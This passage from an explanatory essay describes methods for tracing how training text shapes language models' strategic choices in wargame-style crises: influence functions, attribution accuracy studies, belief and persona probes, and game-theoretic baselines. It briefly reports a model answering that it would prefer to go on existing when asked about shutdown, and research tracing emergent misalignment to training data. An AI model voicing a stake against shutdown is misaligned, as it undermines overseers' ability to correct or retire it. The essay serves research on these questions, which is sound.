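Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $f$ measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of refusing a demand. The last term, $\nabla L$, is the gradient of the prediction error on the document. The minus sign is there because training on the document pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error, and its inverse converts that push into an estimated change in the parameters. The first term converts that change into a change in behaviour. A positive result means giving the document more weight should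 make refusal more likely.

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They reduced the computation by processing dozens of questions together, so they had to calculate each document's gradient only once. When they asked a model about being shut down, it answered that it would prefer to go on existing. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse recounts that one of the most influential documents was a passage about HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's novels. HAL wasn't trying to prevent a shutdown in that passage, so the model hadn't simply copied HAL's behavior.

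The documents that most influence a small model's answer often share only words with the question. In Anthropic's example of a mathematics problem, the top document for an 810-million-parameter model shared only the word "clip" with the problem, while the top document for the 52-billion-parameter model explained similar reasoning. A model's belief about concessions could therefore come from text about strikes, lawsuits or playground bullies, which a search limited to military writing would miss.

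The estimates can be quite inaccurate. In their paper on *Bergson*, a set of open tools for this work, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2, a small older model, 400 times on different selections of text. They compared the actual changes in its predictions with four methods' estimates of those changes.

| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Information required |
|---|---|---|
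| MAGIC | 0.98 | The whole training run, in reconstructable form |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | Several checkpoints |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | The final model and the training text |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | The final model and the training text |

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on the large models. MAGIC is far more accurate because it works backwards through every step of training, but this makes it hard to apply to a large model's pretraining. It is more practical for fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's error on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens.

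The tools can also handle behaviour that has no single correct wording, so they would suit crisis games. The researcher samples many answers from a model, has a second model score each for escalation, and then searches for the training text that made high-scoring answers more likely. Quirke and colleagues report that Jaburi and others used this approach in 2025 to trace emergent misalignment to particular training data, and that filtering out those data reduced the misalignment.

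A strategic assumption would be harder to trace than a fact because the same idea appears in so many documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents contained each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from one to fifty, the share of those documents found with the attribution method EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. With another method, TRAK, the share fell from about 90% to below 10%. A simple keyword search did well throughout because the facts contained unusual names, but a belief about concessions has no such name to search for.

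Part of the trouble is that a word the model already predicts confidently has almost no effect on the standard gradient. If $p$ is the probability of the correct word, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

so at $p=0.99$ the standard gradient is only 1% as large as the alternative. Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

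Removing an influential document may not change the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples that seemed to affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers made the models decline much more or much less often, depending on the new answers, and usually had a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

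A researcher could use the same approach to select influential accounts of crises, then remove them and retrain the model. If this changed the model's choices no more than removing random documents did, the result would count against those accounts as the cause. It would be weaker evidence against transmission in general, because thousands of other passages could contain the same assumption. The researcher could instead rewrite the accounts' endings so that concessions succeed, but if the model then conceded more, that would show the effect of the new endings rather than the original ones.

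### Measurements inside the model

Measuring a model's internal activity could show whether training on strategy changed a belief about consequences or the character the model plays. To measure a belief, researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, then see where a new claim falls along it. Kumar and colleagues found this direction in the original Qwen model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations. After training, each model's activity placed claims from the documents it was trained on closer to "true" than the competing claims. Negating the claims changed the readings as expected, so the measurement wasn't just detecting familiar words.

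A researcher could measure how strongly a model represents "a concession invites the next demand" as true, before and after coercion training. If the measurement didn't change but the model conceded less, a change of belief would be a less likely explanation. If the measurement moved towards "true" but the model's choices stayed the same, training would have changed its belief without affecting its decisions.

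A persona vector is a similar direction for a character or trait. In the simplest method, researchers subtract the model's average activity in one role from its average activity in another:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{hawk}}-\bar h_{\text{diplomat}}$$

They can then measure how far training has moved the model along $v$. In Kumar and colleagues' models, the difference between antisocial and prosocial training had roles such as saboteur, spy and hacker at one end and caregiver and altruist at the other. A shift along $v$ would not by itself show that the documents had changed the model's character, or that this change had made it distrustful.

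The researchers tested that explanation by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity while it runs. Steering along the combined direction for roles and traits made at most a nine-cent difference to the amount of money sent. Limiting the models' drift from the usual assistant character also made little difference. The persona measurement had detected a real effect of training, but that effect apparently didn't drive the choices. A similar measurement for strategy would need the same check, because a model whose internal activity looks more hawkish may be refusing concessions for some other reason.

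### What to compare the players with

Even a perfect record of how training changed a model wouldn't show whether its assumptions were mistaken. Payne argues that simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. League and Dawson also think human play is a fairer standard than perfection. But two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of real decisions near the top of the escalation ladder.

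Human players must also receive the same information as the models. Lamparth and colleagues briefed their experts with slides and gave the models a written prompt with some additional instructions, so a small part of the difference between the experts and the models could have come from how the information was presented. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Gemini and Claude made choices most similar to the human participants', particularly in the first round, but the models didn't converge on a single human-like strategy. Close agreement with experts wouldn't rule out transmission, since the experts may have learned the same assumptions from the same books.

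Game theory offers a standard for judging models' decisions that doesn't depend on how people play. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65% of the baseline games among four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ended in conflict. Whether that is too much depends on how often players following an equilibrium would fight under the same rules.

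A simpler calculation can measure the assumption about concessions directly. Suppose that conceding costs Orvia 10 points, with a probability $q$ of a second demand that costs another 40. If refusing costs $R$ points on average, Orvia should concede when

$$10+40q<R$$

A researcher can leave $q$ out of the prompt and raise $R$ from game to game until the model concedes. If it first concedes at $R=42$, it is acting as if the probability of a second demand were 80%. The researcher can then state in the prompt that the probability is 20%, and the model should now concede at any $R$ above 18. If it still doesn't concede until $R=42$, it is ignoring the stated probability. The model's attitude to risk could also shift these thresholds, so the researcher should measure it separately with simple gambles.

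This test would work well with the matched corpora. If models trained on the coercion and reassurance corpora switched at the same point even when the prompt gave no probability, that would be strong evidence against transmission. If they differed only when the prompt gave no probability, the models would have picked up an assumption from the training text that they could set aside once they had better information.

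For longer games, League and Dawson suggest comparing a language model's decisions with an optimal policy found by reinforcement learning. They say Jon Wetzel and colleagues have begun this work. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024) defines a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the game. The optimal policy earns the highest total reward over time. A program can learn such a policy by trial and error, without training text.

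Payne's code is public, so researchers could train such a program on his nuclear game, with victory as the only reward. The best policy would depend on the opponent, so the program should play against the same language models that took part in the tournament. If the program also never conceded, the territory rule would be enough to explain why Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 never did. But if it won more often by sometimes conceding, the rule couldn't explain their refusal, and an assumption from training would become a much more plausible explanation.
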